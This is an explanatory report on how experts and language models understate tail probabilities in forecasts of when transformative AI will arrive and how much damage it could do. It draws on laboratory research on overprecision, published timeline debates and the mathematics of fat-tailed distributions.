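# Eliciting honest tail probabilities in forecasts of transformative AI

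## What tail probabilities are and why AI forecasts depend on them

A tail probability is the chance that an uncertain quantity turns out far from a forecaster's central guess. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. In forecasts of transformative AI, the tails are very early dates, very late dates, and effects much larger than the central guess. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people give ranges too narrow for the confidence they claim, which leaves too little probability in the tails. Elicitation, the practice of obtaining people's probabilities by questioning them, is meant to correct for this.

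### Reading a forecast of a date

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster holds the following view (an invented one) of when transformative AI will arrive.

| Chance that it has arrived | Date |
|---|---|
| 5% | May 2028 |
| 25% | middle of 2031 |
| 50% | start of 2037 |
| 75% | middle of 2049 |
| 95% | end of 2098 |

The table summarizes a probability distribution, which assigns each stretch of time a share of the total probability. Each date in the table is a quantile, the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. May 2028 is the 5% quantile, and the start of 2037 is the 50% quantile, or median. An interval estimate is a range together with the probability that it contains the true value. The 5% and 95% quantiles bound a 90% interval that runs from May 2028 almost to the end of the century, with 5% of the probability on each side.

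The dates come from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With a median wait of ten years and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log scale, the chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/10)/1.2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. This chance is 9% for two years and 91% for fifty, which leaves a 9% chance of no arrival within fifty years. These probabilities depend on the standard deviation as well as the median.

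The curve is lopsided. It peaks in 2029, but the forecaster gives only a 12% chance of arrival by then, and the average date is 2047. Forecasts of arrival dates tend to have this shape because the arrival can't happen before today but could happen any number of years from now. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also attributes the shape to slower growth in computing power and research labour in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

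The invented forecaster could truthfully answer 2029, 2037 or 2047 if asked for a single year. The same ambiguity affects real forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers treated 2027 as a confident prediction when it was only the year the group had thought most likely. Some then compared that year with a newer median, so part of the delay they reported came from switching statistics. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points of the distribution instead. For an older survey of AI researchers, those points were a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible.

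### Calibration and overprecision

A forecaster's hit rate is the share of their interval estimates that contain the true value. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so a well-calibrated forecaster has a hit rate of about 90% on 90% intervals. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people's 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile contain the right answer less than half the time.

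Moore and Healy also distinguish three errors that researchers had lumped together as overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five quiz answers right but got only three. Overplacement is their term for ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she has the best score in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the truth. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group is overprecise, regardless of how highly its members rate their own ability.

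These errors do not always occur together. On easy quizzes, people tend to underestimate their scores yet believe they beat everyone else, while on hard quizzes they overestimate their scores yet believe they did worse than others. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking reduce it, but none that Moore and Healy reviewed reversed it. A forecaster of AI who is humble about their own skill can therefore still give a range that is too narrow, whether they expect AI early or late.

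Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can compute a hit rate for predictions of its date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones.

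### Two senses of dishonesty

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI within two years at 1%. The forecaster may be dishonest, privately believing 10% but fearing ridicule. Forecasters can also exaggerate, saying 10% when they believe 1%, to get a warning heard. Or the forecaster may sincerely believe 1% but be more confident than the evidence justifies. Events that such forecasters give a 1% chance happen considerably more often than one time in a hundred.

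Concealment and overprecision look the same from outside but need different remedies. Concealment is a problem of incentives, so the remedy is to make honesty the forecaster's best option, for instance by rewarding accuracy or removing the social penalty for an odd opinion. Overprecision needs better ways of asking for the forecast, or a correction afterwards, because rewarding candour does little for forecasters who are already candid unless it also makes them think harder.

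*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, contains such a correction. The group's model forecast when AI would become an Automated Coder, meaning it is good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought these figures were too confident given everything the model might be missing, and cut them to 60% and 80%. His cut raises the chance that the milestone has not been reached by January 2035 from just over 10% to 20%. He based the size of the cut on his own judgement, not on a record of past errors.

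A forecast can lose tail probability even when the forecaster is candid and well calibrated. This loss is called truncation, and it happens when a question, a fitted curve or a method of combining forecasts excludes the tail. A survey that offers no date after 2100 and no "never" option truncates the late tail. Readers can also truncate it by overlooking a condition. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who reads them as unconditional predictions leaves out the later dates that a government slowdown would bring.

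The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoided the problem by answering in two steps. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100, and gave 2050 as the median year if it does. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. Including it gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and moves the median to between 2050 and 2065.

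### Decisions that turn on the tails

A precaution against early arrival can be worth taking even when early arrival is unlikely. Suppose it costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 50 units if transformative AI comes within two years. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever the probability of arrival in that time is above 2%. The invented forecaster above puts that probability at 9% and should take the precaution. A second forecaster, with the same median of 2037 but half the spread on the log scale, puts it at only 0.4% and should not, so knowing a forecaster's median isn't enough to make this decision.

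People with distant medians can still give early arrival a large probability. In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts his median for full automation at 2040, but gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 AI will rapidly speed up its own improvement (an intelligence explosion) and become more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gives that more than 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a workable plan.

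Tail events in AI do happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from outside estimates that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%. One surprise doesn't show that the distribution was wrong, since events given a 4% probability should happen one time in twenty-five, but the group moved its forecasts much earlier in response.

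The late tail matters to anyone whose work takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training specialists. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks for plans that work in both tails. He considers a plan bad if it assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence arrives later.

With rare and very large harms, the problem is size rather than timing. If yearly losses from AI accidents had a 90% chance of being $1 billion, a 9.9% chance of being $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of being $100 trillion, the average would be about $111 billion, and the one-in-a-thousand case would account for nine-tenths of it. A forecaster who rounded that 0.1% down to zero would cut the average to about $11 billion. A fat tail is one that shrinks so slowly that rare extreme values dominate the average.

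Stating a larger tail probability is not always safer, because an inflated tail misleads decisions just as a missing one does. Sarma and colleagues give the familiar case for preparing early, which is that the harm from being unprepared could be severe, while expertise in testing AI systems stays useful even if transformative AI takes until 2050. They also give the case against, which is that money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, badly designed rules favour large incumbents over newcomers, and a planner who can always point to a catastrophic tail can justify almost any expense.

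### Broad timelines and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines", meaning forecasts of transformative AI that cover a wide range of dates. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were misaligned with ours, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

Ord's argument starts from the fact that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree by decades about the date. A forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that an equally able colleague sees the matter more clearly, but among equals that happens about half the time. Ord adds that many of these people have wide distributions themselves. When he wrote earlier in 2026, even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon, had an 80% interval of 2027 to after 2050 for AI at least as good as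 top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, with a median of 2038.

Disagreement among forecasters can overstate or understate uncertainty, though. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters often mean different things by artificial general intelligence, which accounts for part of the spread, although substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. Pooling answers to different questions gives a distribution wider than any one forecaster's uncertainty about any one question. Some of Ord's readers made a similar complaint about his markers for a transformed world, since AI able to seize control, AI that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that doubles the rate of progress might come years apart. Ord accepts this, but answers that with a crisper milestone, planners would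 also have to forecast how it relates to the deadline they care about.

Experts can also all be wrong in the same direction, and then their disagreement understates the uncertainty. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people selected for strong records in forecasting tournaments), AI experts and the general public had all predicted slower progress than occurred. Ord's argument is therefore a good case against narrow ranges, but it helps much less in deciding how wide a range should be.

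Ord concludes that officials should not pick whichever date in the credible range suits them, and that waiting for certainty means accepting late and blunt responses. He also defends slow projects, such as writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Ord thinks the world at large hedges too little against early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more.

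One respondent accepted the wide distribution but denied that it should change what most people do. He or she put the probability of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. The respondent argued that work aimed at early arrival does more good because few people work on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early arrival is more dangerous. Such work would also stay fairly useful if AI came late, whereas work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI came early. Another reader doubted that work aimed at early arrival does little harm in the long run, since AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward.

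Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives early. Suppose work aimed at late arrival is worth 1 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early, while work aimed at early arrival is worth *k* if AI comes early and, say, 0.5 if it comes late. Work aimed at early arrival is then the better choice when *pk* is greater than (1 − *p*)/2. At a 25% chance of early arrival, *k* must exceed 1.5. At 2%, it must exceed 24.5. The objection therefore depends on the size of the early tail as much as Ord's argument depends on the size of the late one. According to the reply, the published odds differed slightly from its author's actual beliefs. They left out some deference to other people's views, which is a reasonable way to keep forecasters from echoing one another, and the full distribution was a bit wider with a later median.

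Evidence on how to get tail probabilities right comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers already know the answers, and from elicitation protocols tested on working experts. Mathematical results on scoring and combining forecasts limit what rewards and averages can achieve. The evidence on AI comes from surveys, forecasting panels and platforms, and the still short record of forecasts that have resolved or that forecasters have revised.

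## Laboratory experiments on overconfident intervals

Psychologists usually test interval estimates on quantities that participants don't know but researchers can look up, such as a country's population or the year of an invention. Each participant answers a batch of questions, so researchers can calculate a hit rate from one session.

### Alpert and Raiffa's extreme quantiles

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), which had circulated in draft since 1969, describes experiments mostly on Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each of ten quantities, the students gave a median, the 25% and 75% quantiles, and two extreme values. The definition of "extreme" differed between groups.

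| Extreme values requested | Intended hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 98% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 99.8% | 60% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | none stated | 53% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | none stated | 62% |

Each row covers at least 500 assessments. The true value should have fallen outside the students' 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles one time in 500, but it did so two times in five, or 200 times as often.

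Alpert and Raiffa then ran three more groups. After these students had assessed ten quantities, the experimenters showed them their results in detail and strongly encouraged them to spread out their extremes. The students then assessed ten new quantities. In two of the groups, the hit rate of 98% intervals rose from 61% to 77%. In the third, which included students from other departments, it rose from 79% to 91%. Feedback helped, but even the best group's intervals missed the true value 9% of the time, more than four times the 2% they should have.

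The middles of the distributions were also too narrow. The range between the 25% and 75% quantiles should contain half of the true values, but before feedback it contained only about a third. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to the three middle quantiles and read the extremes off it, but this did not reduce the number of misses. Asking a forecaster only for the middle of a distribution and extrapolating the tails therefore doesn't avoid overconfidence.

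A consistency check can make overconfidence worse. Hession and McCarthy (1974) asked 37 graduate students about 55 quantities and urged them to make sure their middle range held half their probability. Most of the adjustments they made in response narrowed the range. The true value fell within the middle range 25% of the time and within the 98% interval 53% of the time.

### Ranges, limits and stated confidence

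Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. Some participants gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave a lower limit they were 90% sure the answer exceeded and, separately, an upper limit they were 90% sure it fell below. The two requests are equivalent for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, but the ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, while the intervals formed by separate limits contained it 57% of the time.

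Soll and Klayman also checked whether haphazard variation in interval width could explain the low hit rates. A person whose widths vary this way loses more hits on the intervals that are too narrow than they gain on the ones that are too wide, so their hit rate is low even if their average width is correct. This explained part of the shortfall, but the main cause was that the intervals were too narrow on average, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

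Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen (2005) varied the stated probability instead. If someone's uncertainty follows a bell curve, their 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as their 50% interval. Across five experiments, however, the width of people's intervals hardly changed with the probability requested, whether it was given in numbers or words. Overconfidence was therefore severe for 90% intervals and much milder for 50% intervals. When people were asked how sure they were of their own 90% intervals, the answer could be 50% or less, but the intervals contained the true value even less often than that.

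### Experts and novices

Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for interval estimates about the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. Both groups had expected the experts to be much better calibrated.

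Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found something similar with two-option questions. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, matched so that the students got 76% right on each set. The students were no better calibrated in their own field.

Weather forecasters are the main exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had forecasters give 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, with 132 and 432 forecasts, the intervals contained the actual high 73% and 79% of the time. These forecasters answer almost the same question every day and learn the result a day later.

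Feedback alone doesn't guarantee this result. One expert forecast attendance at two local cinemas 175 times over more than a year, learning the outcome each time. The true figure fell outside the values the expert called astonishing only 5% of the time, but the middle ranges contained it just 37% of the time instead of the intended 50%. The only visible improvement came in the first few days.

### Four explanations

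Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson (2007) attribute narrow intervals to small samples. In their model, a person asked for a city's population recalls a few comparable cities and takes the spread among them as the spread of all such cities. Suppose someone recalls four cities and answers with the smallest and largest populations. If the city in question is a random draw from the same pool, it is equally likely to hold any of the five ranks by size. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so the person's hit rate is 60%. A 90% hit rate would require recalling 19 cities.

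The model also predicts that people will do better at judging an interval than at producing one. On average, the share of a small sample that lies between two given limits matches the share in the population, but the sample's spread is smaller than the population's. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were extremely overconfident when they produced intervals but hardly overconfident when they judged the probability of the same intervals. Overconfidence in producing intervals was related to short-term memory capacity and barely fell with extensive practice.

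Memory can't fully explain overconfident intervals. In an experiment by Brown (1973), 31 people answered 14 questions that each came with extensive historical data. For a question about the consumer price index in December 1970, they saw its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. An interval from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the answer to 11 of the questions. The participants' 98% intervals missed the answer 42% of the time.

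A second explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and move outward too little. If so, stating a best guess first should make intervals narrower and misses more frequent. Soll and Klayman found that asking for a middle estimate along with the two limits did not increase overconfidence. Selvidge (1975) varied the order and found the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Her participants' 98% intervals missed 8% of the time when they gave the middle quantiles first and 16% when they gave the extremes first.

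Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster (1995) proposed that people prefer informative answers to accurate ones. In one of their examples, the true figure for federal education spending was $22.5 billion. Most people preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion, which misses, to one of $20–40 billion, which hits. Yaniv and Foster modelled this preference as a penalty

|*t* − *m*|/*g* + *k* ln *g*,

where *t* is the truth, *m* is the interval's midpoint, *g* is its width and *k* measures how much people dislike vagueness. The narrow estimate has the lower penalty whenever *k* is above about 0.6.

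Even someone with well-calibrated beliefs would give narrow intervals under this rule. The expected penalty is lowest when the width equals the expected distance between the true value and the interval's midpoint, divided by *k*. If their errors are normally distributed, the interval contains the true value 49% of the time at *k* = 0.6 and 31% at *k* = 1. This width doesn't depend on the requested probability, which fits Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that the requested probability hardly affects how wide people make their intervals.

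A preference for informative answers explains Alpert and Raiffa's results less well. Their students named separate points, and a 1% quantile of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million, yet their 98% intervals missed the true value almost half the time. In Soll and Klayman's comparison, too, asking for separate limits only reduced the shortfall in hit rate from 41 percentage points to 23.

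Don Moore's 2023 theory, in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, is the broadest of the four. Moore argues that people are too sure because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong, including some they cannot know about. This would explain why the form of the question matters so much, since some forms bring other possible answers to mind. It also fits an experiment by Walters and colleagues (2017), in which people became less overconfident after considering what information they lacked. The theory applies to any reasoner with incomplete knowledge, including a machine, but it gives no formula for how narrow an interval will be, so it is harder to refute than the sampling model or Yaniv and Foster's penalty.

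The evidence counts most clearly against anchoring. The other three explanations are compatible, and each accounts for something the others don't.

### Whether people mean 90%

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that interval experiments exaggerate overconfidence because participants don't give the intervals researchers ask for. In ordinary conversation, a person asked for a range offers a guess that balances accuracy against informativeness. Someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about half past five says so, rather than saying "between five and eight" to be safe. Dorst and Mandelkern think participants answer the experimenter the same way and largely ignore the unfamiliar phrase "90% confidence interval".

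Dorst and Mandelkern point to three findings that would be odd if people were simply too confident. People give intervals of about the same width whatever probability is requested. After giving ten 90% intervals, people estimated, on average, that six of them were right. People also do better when they give two separate limits than when they give a range. They also simulated agents who have perfectly calibrated beliefs but trade accuracy for informativeness, and the agents' intervals had the same low hit rates as people's.

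On this view, a "90% interval" is often closer to an honest 50% interval. The data on 50% intervals are mixed. Alpert and Raiffa's contained the true value about a third of the time before feedback, but Selvidge's did so 50% to 56% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because Selvidge asked about the participants' own group (how many of them preferred Scotch to bourbon, for example). On two similar questions, the 50% intervals from Alpert and Raiffa's students contained the true value 58% of the time. Their 98% intervals on those questions still missed 17% of the time instead of the expected 2%, and Selvidge's missed 7% to 10%. A distribution can therefore be about right in the middle and have tails that are several times too thin.

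One reader objected that the behaviour would still be irrational if participants understood the question and earned money for being calibrated. Dorst replied that such a reward is hard to design, because anyone paid for getting exactly nine of ten intervals right can give nine absurdly wide ones and one that is certain to miss. He said he knew of no study with a sound incentive, but that overprecision under one would be evidence of at least a local kind of irrationality. Sound incentives exist, since some scoring rules penalise both width and misses so that the honest interval is the best answer.

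Albert Mannes and Don Moore (2013) avoided the wording problem by not asking for intervals. Their participants estimated quantities such as the temperature in their city on past dates, under payoffs that penalized errors in one direction more than the other. People facing such payoffs should shift their estimates in the direction with the smaller penalty, and shift them further the less sure they are.

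For example, suppose the penalty for each degree too low is three times the penalty for each degree too high. The best answer is the 75% quantile. If the person's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, this is 6.7 degrees above their central estimate. Someone who adds only 3 degrees is acting as if the standard deviation were about 4.5.

Mannes and Moore's participants shaded their estimates too little for the size of their errors. Conversational habits can't easily explain this, because participants weren't asked for a range and got no credit for a narrow one. Someone who misunderstood the payoffs would also shade too little, so the experiment is better evidence that overprecision exists than of how large it is. Teigen and Jørgensen also found overconfidence, since their participants' confidence in their own intervals was well below 90% but still too high. The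 measured shortfall comes partly from how people interpret the question and partly from misplaced certainty.

### Intervals from language models

People now ask language models for forecasts, and researchers have begun testing the models' intervals in the same way. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used 500 estimation questions from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, answered to the nearest power of ten. Three small commercial models gave 99% intervals that contained the correct answer about 65% of the time on average. As with Teigen and Jørgensen's participants, the requested confidence level made little difference to the hit rate. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

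Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of the distribution it has inferred, with the tails cut off. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval covers 99% of that, or 64%, and a 90% interval covers 59%. The hit rate can't exceed 65% at any stated level. The same arithmetic nearly matches the results of two of Alpert and Raiffa's groups before feedback, whose 50% intervals contained the true value 33% of the time and whose 98% intervals contained it 61% of the time. It fits the same groups less well after feedback, when no single slice size gives both of their hit rates.

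Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the test closest to real forecasting, *QuantSightBench*. They gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions that news events settled between September 2025 and January 2026, and let the models search older articles. No model's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

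In a smaller comparison of three models, Qin and Andriushchenko found that intervals widened as the stated level rose from 80% to 95%, but not enough, so coverage fell further below the stated level as that level rose. Omitting the level reduced coverage, with GPT-5.4's intervals containing the true value 68% of the time, compared with 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval. The stated level affected these models' intervals more than it affected those of Teigen and Jørgensen's participants.

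Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found far lower hit rates in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, when they asked 11 models for population statistics such as the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw survey data, so the models could not recall them from published figures. The models' 95% intervals contained the correct answer between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with a hit rate of 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

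More reasoning has given inconsistent results. Hobor and colleagues found that it widened intervals somewhat without reliably improving hit rates. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's hit rate from 65% to 73% but had little effect on GPT-5.1's.

Models can also be underconfident when the researcher fixes the interval's width. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Confidence rose as the interval widened, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists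 call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they find it in people. The five models marketed for reasoning were nearly calibrated on average, at 53.5% confidence against 54.2% accuracy, while the other six were about 14 percentage points too confident.

These results give some support to Moore's theory, since a model has neither a human short-term memory nor a reputation to protect. They don't rule out the preference for informative answers, because models learn from human writing and human ratings, both of which may favour a confident, specific reply. The models in all four tests are older than the leading ones at the end of 2026.

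### From quiz questions to long-range forecasts

Forecasts of transformative AI probably also have intervals that are too narrow. Business students, IT professionals and language models all gave overly narrow intervals, on past facts and on future events. Philip Tetlock's long-running survey of political experts also found persistent overconfidence, and people forecasting outside their own field were at least as accurate as the specialists. A forecaster's knowledge of AI is therefore a weak reason to trust the width of their interval.

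The size of the error doesn't carry over as easily, because hit rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Researchers who choose surprising facts will find more overconfidence than they would with a fair sample of questions. Careful wording can also remove the part of the shortfall that comes from conversational habit, so a practised forecaster who gives separate quantiles may do better than a student who gives a range.

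Other differences make long-range forecasts harder. In a production-management game that Pickhardt and Wallace ran with 32 graduate students, true values fell outside the students' extreme quantiles 7% of the time for events one simulated day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three. The students failed to widen their intervals enough as the horizon lengthened, though the game doesn't show how the error grows over decades. Long-range forecasters also lack the daily results that weather forecasters learn from. Finally, a forecaster's dates for several AI milestones may all depend on one assumption, such as continued growth in computing power, and so may all be wrong together, whereas the answers to quiz questions are largely unrelated.

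People sometimes do well when they forecast whether an event will happen. Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, and the answers were close to calibrated except near 0%, near 100% and, oddly, around 70%. Participants were also often wrong when they were certain in an experiment by Staël von Holstein, which asked them to spread their probability over five ranges for a stock's future movement. They put all of it on a single range in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and they were right in 12 of those 40.

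## How narrow intervals distort estimates of dates and damage

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 3 to 30 years for the arrival of transformative AI. If their intervals contain the truth less than 90% of the time, the two tails should together have more than the 10% probability the forecast gives them. How much more depends on how often the intervals actually contain the truth and on the probability curve fitted to the interval's two limits.

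### Widening a range of dates

If a lognormal forecast has a 90% interval of 3 to 30 years, its median is √(3 × 30), or about 9.5 years, because the curve is symmetric on a log scale. The upper limit is the 95% quantile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on that scale. The distance is ln(30/9.5), or 1.15, so the standard deviation is 1.15/1.645, or 0.70. The chance of arrival within 2 years is then Φ(ln(2/9.5)/0.70), or about 1.3%, and the chance of a wait longer than 50 years is about 0.9%.

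Suppose that such intervals contain the truth only half the time. The limits of 3 and 30 years then become the 25% and 75% quantiles, which are 0.674 standard deviations from the median on a log scale, so the log standard deviation is 1.15/0.674, or 1.71. The median stays the same, but the chance of arrival within 2 years rises to 18%, and the chance that arrival takes more than 50 years rises to 17%. An honest 90% interval would run from about seven months to 157 years.

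The 50% hit rate comes from laboratory quizzes, and applying it to AI dates is an assumption, so milder corrections deserve a look too.

| Real hit rate of the "90%" interval | Log standard deviation | Arrival within 2 years | Wait beyond 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no correction) | 0.70 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.90 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 70% | 1.11 | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 1.37 | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.71 | 18% | 17% |

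The correction in the last row makes the interval 2.4 times as wide on the log scale, which is about the widening needed in the worst cases in Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. Even the mildest correction, in the 80% row, can change a decision. It raises the chance of arrival within two years from below 2% to above 2%, which matters if a precaution is worth taking only above that threshold.

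The choice of curve also matters, as it does when researchers fit curves to survey answers. A normal curve through 3 and 30 years has a median of 16.5 years, compared with 9.5 for a lognormal. Widening the normal curve to match a 50% hit rate puts a fifth of its probability on dates before today. The lognormal puts none there, but a forecaster who gives only two limits still lets whoever fits the curve determine the median.

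Some models of AI progress have a longer late tail than any row of the table. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study AI that speeds up its own improvement. In the simplest version, progress becomes infinite (in practice, the model breaks down) after a wait of 1/(*εg*), where *g* is the current growth rate and *ε* measures how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. The wait is about 17 months if *ε* is 0.39, but could be extremely long if *ε* is close to zero. Li and colleagues spread *ε* over an illustrative range, using only positive values so that progress is certain to become infinite eventually. The median wait is still 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7.4% chance that it exceeds ten. Doubling the time only halves the probability of a longer wait, so the mean wait is infinite.

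When Li and colleagues fix the parameter *ε*, so that only the timing of discoveries is random, long waits become exponentially unlikely. A modeller who sets every parameter to its best estimate can therefore remove most of the late tail without noticing. The figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

### The same error in an estimate of damage

If the same limits are amounts of money, the forecaster's 90% interval for the damage from an AI accident is $3 billion to $30 billion, with a median of $9.5 billion. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(*σ*²/2), where *σ* is the log standard deviation. The mean is therefore $12 billion with the stated interval's *σ* of 0.70, and $41 billion with the *σ* of 1.71 that corrects for a 50% hit rate. This correction multiplies the mean by about 3.4 but does not change the median. Correcting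 for a 60% hit rate doubles the mean, and correcting for a 70% hit rate raises it by 45%.

The increase comes from the upper tail. The correction raises the probability of a loss above $30 billion from 5% to 25%, and the share of the mean that such losses contribute from 17% to 85%. Truncation also has a larger effect after the correction. If a questionnaire recorded every loss above $100 billion as $100 billion, the uncorrected mean would hardly change, but the corrected mean would drop from $41 billion to $24 billion.

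The corrected mean is much less certain than the corrected tail probabilities. A hit rate measures how often the truth falls outside an interval, but not how far outside. Half of the $41 billion mean comes from losses above $175 billion, which have a 4% chance, and neither the forecaster's limits nor the laboratory results show that the lognormal curve is accurate for losses that large.

A Pareto distribution has a fatter tail. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance of a loss above *x* is *x*^(−*α*), where *α* is the tail index and a lower index means a fatter tail. The mean is *α*/(*α* − 1), and losses above *x* contribute a share *x*^(1 − *α*) of it. With an index of 1.1:

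- The mean is 11, and 93% of losses are smaller than that.
- The chance of a loss above 1,000 is 1,000^(−1.1), or about 0.05%.
- The share of the mean from those losses is 1,000^(−0.1), or about 50%.

The largest 1 in 2,000 losses therefore contributes as much to the mean as the other 1,999 combined. If the tail index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

Fat tails can arise from modest uncertainty about a growth rate. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), a paper about pandemics, gives the example of a quantity that grows to *e*^*r*. If *r* follows an exponential distribution, with a chance *e*^(−*λr*) of exceeding any value *r*, then the chance that the quantity exceeds *x* is *x*^(−*λ*). This is a Pareto tail with index *λ*, and more uncertainty about *r* lowers the index. The same holds for anything that compounds, such as economic output.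 A forecaster whose range for the growth rate is slightly too narrow may therefore be badly wrong about the average result.

Past data are little help in estimating the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution. According to Taleb and his co-authors, it would take 10^14 observations from a Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.13 to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve. They regard the mean as unforecastable in practice when the index is 2.5 or less. The index is easier to estimate than the mean.

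### Yes-or-no forecasts and expected losses

Suppose that losses follow the Pareto distribution with index 1.1, but a forecaster gives a 0% chance to any loss above 1,000. The correct probability that the next loss will exceed 1,000 is 0.05%. The Brier score, a common way of marking yes-or-no forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this mistake worsens the forecaster's score by 0.0005², or 0.00000025. The forecaster has a 95% chance of a perfect record on a hundred independent questions like this one. Yet ruling out losses above 1,000 halves the forecaster's estimate of the expected loss.

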